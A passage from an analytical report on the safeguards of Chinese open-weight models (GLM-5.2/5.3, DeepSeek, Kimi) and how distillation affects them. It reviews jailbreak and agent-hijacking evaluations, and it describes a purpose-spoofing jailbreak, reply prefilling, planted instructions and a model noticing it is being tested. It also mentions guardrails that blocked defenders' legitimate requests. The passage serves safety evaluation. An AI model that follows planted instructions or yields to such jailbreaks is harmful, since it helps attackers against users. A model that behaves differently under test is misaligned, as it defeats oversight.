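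Reliability matters at least as much to an army as to a civilian user. Fine-tuning can damage it along with refusals. Llama 3.1's general knowledge score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples. T-Tech warns that T-pro 2.0 may be slightly worse than the original Qwen at using tools and other agent tasks, because T-Tech did not train it specifically for them. A planning system that invents a supply depot endangers the army that relies on it, and the error may be hard to spot among 10,000 scenarios.

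Armies test their equipment, but not necessarily for everything a civilian regulator would. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, contrasts procurement that aims at compliance with procurement that relies on battlefield results, and argues that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards more lethal choices. Combat rigorously tests whether a weapon hits its target, but not whether it spares civilians, unless the army counts their deaths as failures. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The V2U is not known to contain a downloaded language model, but the same army would decide which faults in such a model were worth fixing.

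A military system must also obey the right people. Russian doctrine gives AI a supporting role and leaves decisions to commanders, according to CSIS. A model in this role needs to follow limits on its task, stop when told to, and reject orders from anyone without authority. An army would want to keep this last kind of refusal, much as it wants a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Fine-tuning a model to comply with every request could weaken this refusal. Obedience also depends on the equipment around the model. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2U drones found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, so a commander presumably cannot call one back after launch.

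Because AI models follow instructions, an enemy can make an AI agent act on its behalf by planting instructions in the data the agent reads. This is called agent hijacking. Intelligence systems are especially exposed because they read intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts that the enemy may have written. The enemy might, for example, plant an instruction to leave a certain unit out of a summary. In a simpler attack on Russian forces in early 2025, someone circulated an altered version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that troops used for military maps, with hidden spyware that sent out their locations, contacts and files. Running software on a closed network makes it harder to steal data this way, and checking where a file came from helps to catch altered copies. Neither measure stops a model from following instructions planted in a document that analysts give it.

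## Safety work by the developers who are catching up

A developer can add refusals, screening and tests before release, whatever its model has learned from a foreign model. Outsiders can download open weights and try to break the refusals, but they rarely see the screening software or the results of the developer's internal tests.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking, at least partly through Z.ai's own training. Selected security partners tried the model first. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai added software to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company also said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing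 AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The screening, monitoring and identity checks depend on Z.ai's own service. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release, Axios reported. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The same article reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence while still holding back the full model.

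GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a company needs a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion and it wants to offer the model as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies, which have many users but also the staff to screen them. Smaller hosts need no review, and criminals would ignore the licence.

Z.ai has disclosed much more about what the model can do than about how safe it is. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports scores on 16 tests of ability, including three on hacking, with detailed notes on how Z.ai ran most of them. It has no scores for refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, and no findings from the two-week safety evaluation. The card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

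Others have tested the weights since then. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's simulated attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Some of this may be deliberate, because Z.ai wants the model to help with authorised security testing, which can look much like an attack. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone with enough computing power can check its results on GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a study of the model's hacking ability on 30 October, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

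GLM-5.3 does refuse some requests. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an anonymous user complained that it refuses more than GLM-5.2 and uses "exactly the same language and reasoning" as Claude. The user thought Z.ai had forgotten to filter Claude's refusals out of its training data. If so, GLM-5.3 would have learned these refusals from Claude by accident. But one user's impression is very weak evidence, and Z.ai could have written similar refusals itself.

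### What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish

DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. The evaluation accompanied a *Nature* paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and the team expanded its account of safety in response to peer reviewers.

The researchers used six public collections of safety questions and wrote their own questions about discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics. They tested R1 alone and with the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs around its hosted version. This system searches each conversation for listed keywords. If it finds any, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer.

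DeepSeek rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the risk control system. The difference was greatest for jailbreaks, most of which got unsafe answers from R1 alone but very few with the system. People who download R1 don't get the system. DeepSeek recommended that they add similar controls and published the instructions it gives the reviewing model, so a host could build a rough equivalent fairly easily.

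This report is useful and unusually candid, but it mostly measures whether R1 will answer a harmful question. It doesn't establish how much the answer would help someone make a weapon. Measuring that requires expert graders or trials in which people attempt parts of the work.

Alibaba has released some of its safety software, which anyone can download along with its Qwen models. The Qwen3Guard classifiers, published in September 2025, label prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe, and one version can check an answer while the model is still writing it.

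Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 has a short section on testing the model against attacks. The team used an open-source tool to generate adversarial prompts and compared Kimi K2 with DeepSeek and Qwen models, but not with any American models. Kimi K2 handled direct harmful requests well but did worse when the attacker escalated gradually over several messages. A year later, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development, according to CAISI.

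### What Chinese law requires before release

Chinese law mainly regulates AI services, not the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials also test the model. The measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China. Publishing weights for foreigners to download therefore seems to need no approval, although a developer that also runs a chatbot in China must get approval for the chatbot.

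The pass marks come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. A national standard with similar requirements followed in November 2025.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
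| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, privacy or reputation |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in a medical service |

The developer must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of at least 300 of these. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these. This second test discourages developers from passing the first by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

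None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking or weapons of mass destruction. The document tells developers to pay attention to the danger that a model could help write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for this. The listed risks partly overlap with these dangers, since a model trained to refuse requests promoting terrorism might also refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

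A 95% pass mark also makes more sense for offensive content than for weapons. The harm from forbidden political remarks is roughly proportional to how often a chatbot makes them, but an attacker who wants weapon instructions can keep asking and needs only one good answer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. American developers look for universal jailbreaks partly for this reason, while the Chinese refusal test includes no such search.

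A Chinese model can therefore meet its legal requirements and still be weak against misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

### Political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking

A developer can change a model a great deal when the law gives it a strong reason to, as censorship shows. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's newly released open-weight reasoning model, by asking it politically sensitive questions in four languages. On average, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and it showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, which was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

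Moonshot may not have trained all of this into the model deliberately. Text on the Chinese web has passed through state censorship, so a model could learn some of the party's claims in pretraining. But R1-0528 was more censored than the original R1, and DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so pretraining cannot explain that difference. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives, which suggests deliberate training.

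Claude and OpenAI's models readily discuss subjects that Chinese law restricts. If Moonshot and DeepSeek distilled these models, as their accusers say, both laboratories still produced models with restrictions of their own. A developer could likewise train a distilled model to refuse help with weapons, even if the outputs it was distilled from contained no such refusals.

Differences between languages matter for safety too. Moonshot may have had little reason to censor answers in Arabic, because its legal duties concern the public in mainland China. But a restriction on answers about weapons would be nearly useless if it worked in only one language, since an attacker could translate the question.

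### Voluntary risk frameworks

Chinese institutions have begun to address these dangers in non-binding documents. TC260 and other bodies published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. It also warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it. The framework proposes grading risks by where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it, but leaves the exact thresholds to others.

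Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI in July 2025. Under the framework, developers set two thresholds for each danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons: a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that models must not cross. Developers can release a model below the yellow line as usual. A model between the two lines needs stronger protections and a more controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should stop deploying it and, if necessary, stop developing it. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and concluded that none had crossed a red line, though it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

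This is close to the approach in American developers' frameworks, but Shanghai AI Laboratory does not control what Z.ai or Moonshot releases. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, joined American and other companies in promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, rated developers in July 2026.

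### How outside experts rate the developers

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of them, Yi Zeng, heads a government-linked AI safety institute in Beijing. The table gives the grades of the eight Chinese and American companies. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, and "current harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy and incident handling.

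| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |

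Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, and better than xAI overall. They did much worse on risk assessment, which all three Chinese companies failed. This fits China's approach, which sets pass marks for content but gives only general advice about weapons and hacking. The reviewers also attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation rather than to the companies' own safety leadership.

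The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute relied mostly on public information and a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer. A company that tested its models carefully but kept the results secret would get a poor grade. Z.ai answered the survey, and the reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers. The index does not rate Moonshot. It includes evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so Z.ai got no credit for delaying GLM-5.3.

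### Whether safety work is catching up

Chinese developers are probably taking safety more seriously. DeepSeek published its evaluation of R1 long after it released the weights, whereas Z.ai ran extra tests before releasing GLM-5.3. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Wagner took the delay of GLM-5.3 as evidence that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights, though his employer, Concordia AI, helped write the Shanghai framework and has an interest in such progress. Training basic refusals also takes little compute, so a shortage of chips is a poor reason to omit them.

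Hacking ability, however, is improving faster than the protections against its misuse. In UK AISI's tests, the best open-weight models of January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models at hacking, while GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind. Over a similar period, the Future of Life Institute lowered Z.ai's overall grade from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F. Anthropic spent about two months strengthening its safeguards between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5. Z.ai allowed two weeks before an irreversible release, and simple techniques still got around its safeguards.

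The American safety practices used as a standard for comparison are changing too. The institute also lowered the grades of OpenAI and xAI, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. American companies' stricter safeguards can also obstruct defenders. Axios reported that after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests.

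More refusals would therefore not automatically make GLM-5.3 safer. Z.ai would have to make it better at distinguishing investigators from intruders, which is difficult when both ask for the same code. Anthropic and OpenAI can partly avoid this problem by checking who their customers are. Z.ai can do the same on its own service, but a downloaded copy of the model receives only the text of the request, in which an intruder can claim to be an investigator.

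## What tests of Chinese open-weight models found

The US government has repeatedly tested the leading Chinese models since 2025, and nonprofits, security companies and Anthropic have published their own tests. Together, these tests show fairly well how the models respond to misuse. They are much weaker evidence about whether copying explains those responses, because in most comparisons the Chinese and American models differ in several ways.

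### DeepSeek's models in 2025

In early 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automatic jailbreaking program to test DeepSeek's R1 and five American models on 50 prompts from HarmBench. According to SecurityWeek, all 50 attacks worked on R1. At least some failed on each of the other models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also has open weights.

The US government's first large evaluation, by CAISI, followed on 30 September. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss). R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

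CAISI also tested agent hijacking and found that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked. The rates could have been 60% and 5%, for example, or 12% and 1%.

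CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The department's interest is a good reason to scrutinize the report's methods. But slanted questions alone can't easily explain a gap between 94% and 8%, and Cisco's researchers had already found the original R1 very easy to jailbreak.

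### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next two evaluations did not test safeguards. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 covered abilities and censorship, and its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered abilities and cost.

CAISI estimated from nine benchmarks that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's own results had placed V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that were not public. UK AISI estimated a smaller gap in hacking, of four to seven months.

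Ten days after CAISI's report, the research organisation FAR.AI tested what CAISI had left out. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked V4 Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every direct request, so a test limited to direct requests would have found no failures. But each of the three kinds of jailbreak they then tried succeeded at least 98% of the time in every subject.

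The attacks took little skill. The researchers estimate that two of them would take an attacker 45 and 150 minutes. The third takes about 15 minutes because it reuses a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. That jailbreak worked on V4 Pro without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so these results include any system-level safeguards that DeepSeek applies to API customers. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its risk control system stopped most jailbreaks of R1. Either DeepSeek doesn't apply an equivalent system to the API, or the system has become much less effective. DeepSeek should have been able to block one widely shared jailbreak easily on its own servers.

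### GLM-5.2

CAISI tested safeguards again in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It is the most detailed public test of a Chinese model's safeguards. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards.

CAISI ran the model in a compressed format that Z.ai seems to use for customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. For comparison, it tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from their weights, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus in their publicly available form.

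For one test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, such as planning an attack, writing malicious code, carrying out sabotage or evading security software. Each request included a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 public jailbreaks on every model and reported the most effective one for each. Even with its most effective jailbreak, GLM-5.2 complied with only a low percentage of requests.

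CAISI also measured how useful each response was by counting how many of the details needed for a helpful answer it included. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This can happen when a jailbreak surrounds the request with so much misleading text that the model loses track of it. Counting only how often the model doesn't refuse would make such a jailbreak look more dangerous than it is.

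The other hacking test used ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. Each task supplies the flawed software and the patch that fixes it. The model can take up to 300 turns, and CAISI recorded how far it got before a safeguard stopped it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, but ten are too few to show that it never would. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time.

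### Refusing a purpose and refusing a task

GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to a user's stated purpose than to how dangerous the work is. For example, one user might ask for code to break into a former employer's server, while another might supply a flawed program and ask for code that exploits the flaw. The purpose stated in the first request is a reason to refuse it. The second request could come from a criminal, a student or the company that wrote the program, and the code might be equally dangerous in all three cases.

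When a model refuses requests based on their stated purpose, an attacker can get around the refusal by leaving out the purpose or inventing a harmless one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that telling GLM-5.2 "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks" was enough to get its help. CAISI's 30 requests could not have revealed this weakness, because they all included an openly malicious purpose.

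SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got similar results on dangerous tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its "dual-use" biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. SaferAI also put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in these subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, but both results could easily come from a model that refuses requests based on their stated purpose.

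Zero refusals of dual-use tasks can be acceptable, since a model that refused them all would be useless to vaccine researchers and security staff. Whether GLM-5.2 should have refused each task depends on how much harm a malicious user could do with the result, which a refusal count doesn't measure.

CAISI's biology results are more worrying in one respect, because GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than American models did, although less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so wrong instructions could score as highly as correct ones. The results therefore do not show how much GLM-5.2's answers would help someone make a weapon.

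### Resistance to hijacking

GLM-5.2's best safety result was in agent hijacking. CAISI put the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and planted instructions in each of these to make it carry out one of four malicious tasks. The testers chose from 31 published attacks, picking the best one for each situation on one set of examples and measuring its success on another so that lucky successes would not inflate the result. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

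CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI ran this part of the test five times, with only one malicious task and one place to plant the instructions, so it was right to call the model only "potentially more robust".

The perfect score against published attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can train a model on those attacks, or the attacks may suit older models better. In earlier work, CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks designed for the new version succeeded far more often than the known ones did.

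A public competition gave a better idea of what determined attackers can do. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. If most of the 31 published attacks were developed on weak models, GLM-5.2 could resist them all and still be fairly easy to hijack.

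More capable models were not consistently better at resisting hijacking in the competition, so GLM-5.2's result probably does not come only from its general ability. Z.ai may have trained it specifically to ignore planted instructions. It is too early to conclude that Chinese models as a group have improved since R1-0528, because the two evaluations tested different companies' models with different attacks.

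### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Most official testing since July has measured how well the newest models can hack. UK AISI and CAISI published no separate tests of Kimi K3's refusals or its resistance to hijacking.

Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, tested Kimi K3 in August in two configurations. Scores for misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between the two. Some of the apparent refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting the model, so another customer using the same weights might get an answer. A single refusal rate for "Kimi K3" can be misleading unless the tester specifies the host and its settings.

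The audit also found that Kimi K3 almost always recognised that it was in a test. This is a problem for every evaluation of its behaviour, because the model might behave better in a test than with a real user. Anzen Research saw this awareness even when the model did nothing wrong, so it isn't proof of deception.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues concluded from their own jailbreak tests that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". GLM-5.2 had resisted CAISI's public jailbreaks, but the two findings cannot show whether Z.ai's safeguards had become weaker. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using single requests with a stated malicious purpose and a fixed set of jailbreaks, and the two groups' results are not on the same scale. A comparison would require the same test on both models. Fasano and colleagues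 compared GLM-5.3 with Claude models that had their full safeguards on, as CAISI did with its American models.

### Complete services and bare weights

In CAISI's safeguard tests, classifiers could intercept a dangerous request to GPT-5.5 or Opus, but not one to the Chinese models. Suppose a model complies with a share *m* of harmful requests and the host's classifiers let through a share *s* of those it would answer. The share that gets an answer is

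*c* = *m* × *s*

With bare weights, *s* is 1, so a test of GLM-5.2 measures *m* directly. A test of an American service measures only *c*.

In the 2025 tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%. If the American companies had no effective classifiers, their models must have refused far more often than DeepSeek's. But if their models alone would also have complied 94% of the time, classifiers that let through one request in twelve would have produced the same 8%. Classifiers probably account for some of the gap, but not all of it.

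It is unclear how much screening the American models had in that evaluation. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through the vendors' APIs. That is plausible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 private. CAISI presumably reached those two through a hosted service, which may have screened some requests.

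The GLM-5.2 assessment has enough information on exploit development to separate the two kinds of safeguard a little. CAISI measured the American models' hacking ability with their system-level safeguards off but their trained refusals still active. These are the average ExploitBench scores across all 41 tasks.

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
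| Mythos Preview | 57.2% |

The American models could not have scored this well if they had refused most of the tasks, so their trained refusals evidently don't prevent exploit development either, at least when the request contains no malicious purpose. That GLM-5.2 does the same work is poor evidence that it lost a refusal through distillation, since the American models it might have learned from seem to do it too. The public versions of American models have more protection, but much of it comes from the host.

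No equivalent evidence exists for biology. The American models might refuse more biological questions because of better training, because classifiers block the questions, or both. CAISI already has access to versions without the system-level safeguards, so it could repeat its biology test on those versions and compare the results with GLM-5.2's.

A host can also make a model easier to attack. Li and colleagues at Huawei, who tested eight commercial models as well as open ones, warn about services that let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. One of FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro used this feature of DeepSeek's API. Anyone running downloaded weights can also write the beginning of a reply, so a closed service without the feature has a safety advantage even if its model is no better trained.

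Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 was safer than all three open-weight models, and attributed part of the gap to what their reasoning traces exposed. An open-weight model may work out a harmful answer in its trace before refusing to give it, and anyone running the model can read the trace. A closed model might do the same without the tester seeing it. Counting the trace makes sense when measuring how much a user can learn, but it exaggerates the difference between the models' dispositions if one model's trace is hidden.

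### American open-weight models as a fairer comparison

Comparing Chinese models with American open-weight ones avoids most of these problems, because testers can run both without classifiers and read both reasoning traces. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a particularly good match for the DeepSeek models of 2025 because it was similarly capable. CAISI reported these scores, in percent, for hacking, programming and science.

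| Test | gpt-oss | R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |

The DeepSeek models were somewhat worse than gpt-oss at hacking and better at science, but in hacking all three were much closer to each other than to GPT-5. Comparing their refusals would be far more informative than comparing those of R1-0528 and GPT-5. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation, but its published summary gives only a combined jailbreaking figure for the American models.

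Li and colleagues made the best available comparison, testing 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, in that order. The researchers attribute this partly to how these models reason about requests and reconsider their answers. OpenAI's models have fairly strong refusals even though anyone can download their weights, so open weights alone don't explain weak refusals. Alibaba's model did nearly as well, which is evidence against weak refusals being a general feature of Chinese models. The researchers work for a Chinese company, but it would have had little to gain from ranking an OpenAI model first.

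Qwen3-Next's result does not show that safety survives what the accusers call illicit distillation. The campaigns with published figures that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba took place between April and July 2026, after the Huawei study appeared in January. Nobody has published evidence that Claude's answers helped train Qwen3-Next.

The Ubicloud study also tested an American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Like the Chinese models, it was less safe than Opus 4.8, both on standard tests and when an automated attacker adapted to each model. Some of the gap between Opus and the Chinese models is therefore probably due to a general difference between closed and open models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from another company, Superagent.sh.

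Model families differ so much in their safety training that country of origin and openness are poor guides to a model's safety. *aiXamine (2026)* concludes that a model's safety profile depends on how developers align it, not on its size alone. One model in that comparison had open weights, but its safety tuning was so thorough that its results were closer to those of Claude 4.5 than to those of Llama and Qwen.

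### An experiment that would isolate distillation

Even a perfect comparison between gpt-oss and DeepSeek would not show the effect of distillation on refusals, because the companies also used different pretraining data, safety training and reinforcement learning, any of which could explain a difference. None of the government evaluations compares a distilled model with an otherwise identical model that was not distilled.

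Smaller studies compare distilled models with originals more directly. *aiXamine* compares Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B with distilled models built on the same architectures. It also measures, on 50 adversarial prompts, how far each distilled model's internal representation has moved from the original's. Such tests can show that two related models differ, but distillation may not be the cause, because the original's developer may have given it safety training that the distilled model never had. Comparisons of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with instruct models had the same problem.

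A better experiment would start with several identical copies of one pretrained model about as large as a leading laboratory's models. The researchers would train one group of copies on a teacher's answers to a million programming and mathematics questions. They would train a control group on the same questions with equally good answers from another source, such as the model's own computer-checked solutions. Training on ordinary helpful answers can weaken refusals whoever wrote them, so comparing the distilled models with untouched copies would wrongly attribute to the teacher any harm caused by fine-tuning in general.

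Half of each group would then receive identical safety training. If *c* is the share of harmful requests a model answers, the effect of the teacher is

*D* = *c*(distilled) − *c*(control)

and the researchers would calculate it separately for the models with and without safety training. Suppose *D* is 20 points without safety training and close to zero with it. Distillation would then do real damage that a careful developer could repair, and a weak finished model would mainly be evidence of poor safety training. If *D* stayed at 20 points, the teacher's influence would have survived the repair. A negative *D* would mean that the teacher had made the student safer, which is possible if some of its caution passes through ordinary answers.

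The experiment would need several training runs for each condition. Dang and colleagues trained three student models from the same destructive teacher, and they turned out very differently, so comparing a single pair of models could give almost any result. The experiment would also need more than the 30 harmful requests CAISI used. If two models each answer about half of 30 requests, the difference between their rates is uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. With 1,000 requests, that falls to about 4 points.

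The tests could combine the best parts of the existing ones. They should include both openly malicious requests and equally dangerous tasks with an innocent purpose, since GLM-5.2 treated these so differently. Hijacking attacks should adapt to each model, and biologists should check whether the answers are correct. The researchers should test every model as bare weights and then behind the same set of classifiers, to find out whether a host could make up for whatever distillation had removed.

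Very few organisations could do this at the scale of Kimi K3, but some already have most of what they need. Thinking Machines could train a second version of Inkling without the data from Kimi K2.5 and publish the comparison. Anthropic could distil Claude into an open-weight model itself without breaking anyone's terms of use. It also has records of the questions it says the Chinese laboratories asked, so it could train the model on Claude's answers to much the same questions.

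## What access controls and anti-distillation measures do to safety

American companies and the US government are trying to stop unauthorised distillation before any experiment has shown what it does to safety. Most of their measures reduce the number or usefulness of the answers a distiller can collect, which should mean fewer and weaker copies. The safety of the remaining copies is harder to predict, because a laboratory that loses access to Claude might make do with fewer answers, use a less careful teacher model, or do more of its own training.

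### Hiding Claude's reasoning

Anthropic has focused on protecting Claude's reasoning traces, which it says distillers want most. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained one student model on full traces from Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and the second scored 71.8%.

Programs that use Claude through its API receive its reasoning as an encrypted block, which they send back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers could get Claude to reveal this reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. API accounts created since 31 August 2026 cannot make such edits with several recent models, and no API account can make them with Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Some models also accept a block only from the account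 that created it or a linked one, so a distiller whose account Anthropic has banned cannot easily continue from another account.

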